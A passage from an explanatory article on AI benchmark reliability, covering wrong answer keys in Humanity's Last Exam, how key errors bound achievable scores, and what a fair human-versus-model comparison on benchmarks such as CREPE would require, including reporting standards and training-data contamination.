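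In 2025, the research company FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research and concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to verify the answers fully. Scale AI ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. On a health-related subset, the rate of disagreement rose from 18% to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

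Wrong keys affect such an exam differently from CREPE, because a question with many possible answers offers little chance of making the same mistake as the key. If the key is wrong on a share e of the questions and a model never matches a wrong key, then

true accuracy = score / (1 − e), assuming the model does equally well on questions with right and wrong keys

A score of 74.2% then implies the following:

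| Share of wrong keys | Perfect expert's score | True accuracy implied by a score of 74.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 74% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 18% | 82% | 90% |
| 29% | 71% | Over 100%, which is impossible |

The last row shows that 29% can't be the rate of wrong answers in the key for the whole exam unless the model reproduces some of them. The simplest explanation is that other subjects have fewer errors than chemistry and biology. Some of the answers that FutureHouse called misleading may also be defensible. A model with web access, or one trained on pages that discuss the exam, could also have picked up the official answers, including the wrong ones.

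If wrong answer keys are anywhere near as common in other subjects as Scale AI found, much of the remaining gap to 100% comes from errors in the key. Further gains would be hard to interpret, because a model could score higher by learning those errors.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in tests described in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026). This score can't be compared directly with the 74.2%, because the models and the questions both differ. Measuring the effect of cleaning the answer key would require running the same model, with the same tools, on questions from both sets and reporting separately on those whose answers had changed. On a cleaner set, a missed question is more likely to be the model's error, so the 68% probably leaves more real room for improvement than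 a similar score on the original exam.

### What a like-for-like comparison needs

A model and a person should face the same questions, with the same evidence, tools and time. Few benchmark reports contain enough detail to tell whether they did. In the *HumanVQA* audit of 101 image benchmarks, Kang and colleagues found that only one of the 49 human baselines had a time limit, 28 didn't state how many people took part, and only one gave the screen resolution.

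Kang and colleagues also measured how much testing conditions affect human scores, using 960 questions about images. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question answered 66.9% correctly. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked answered 81.0% correctly. Of the 20 models tested, 13 scored above 66.9% and six scored above 81.0%.

People can score higher than they did even in the better condition. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% on a benchmark that requires spotting small details, although its makers had reported a human score of about 99%. The study used a sample of 96 questions and showed images at a fixed size, so people couldn't zoom in. Kang and colleagues recommend allowing people to zoom on such tests, or stating that the display limited the human score.

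The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* came out after CREPE and was written for other subjects, but most of it applies to CREPE's human scores.

| What STREAM asks for | What Yu and colleagues report for people who searched |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Two |
| Qualifications and recruitment | No education or subject knowledge |
| Scores with a measure of uncertainty | A combined score, without separate scores for the two workers |
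| Resources available | The web, except Reddit and Quora |
| Time allowed and time spent | Not reported |
| Pay or other incentives | Not reported |
| Differences from the model's test | Partly: the best model had only five Wikipedia passages |

If a test has no human baseline, STREAM asks the test's makers to explain why and to offer another point of comparison, such as a threshold chosen by a panel of experts.

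A fair test of a current model on CREPE would use the 186 questions that people judged under each condition, or a larger set with new human answers. The model would label each question once, without seeing the gold label, and researchers would calculate macro-F1 from those labels. In the with-reference condition, the model would read the comment and receive the same instruction people did to treat it as true. In the search-only condition, it would have the same web access as people did.

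Giving people and models equal time is harder, because a model can read dozens of pages in the time a person needs for one. The Databricks study of Treasury documents addressed this by reporting minutes per question for both people and AI agents. Researchers could also set several time limits and show how each score changes.

It may be impossible to give models and humans equal evidence on the original questions, because blocking Reddit during a search doesn't remove what a model learned from Reddit in training. CREPE's questions date from 2018 and 2019, and its labels have been public since 2022, so a current model may already have seen the top comment, the label or both. The model's search-only score would then be partly a with-reference score. Avoiding this requires questions posted after the model's training data ends, with new labels and new human scores for both conditions.
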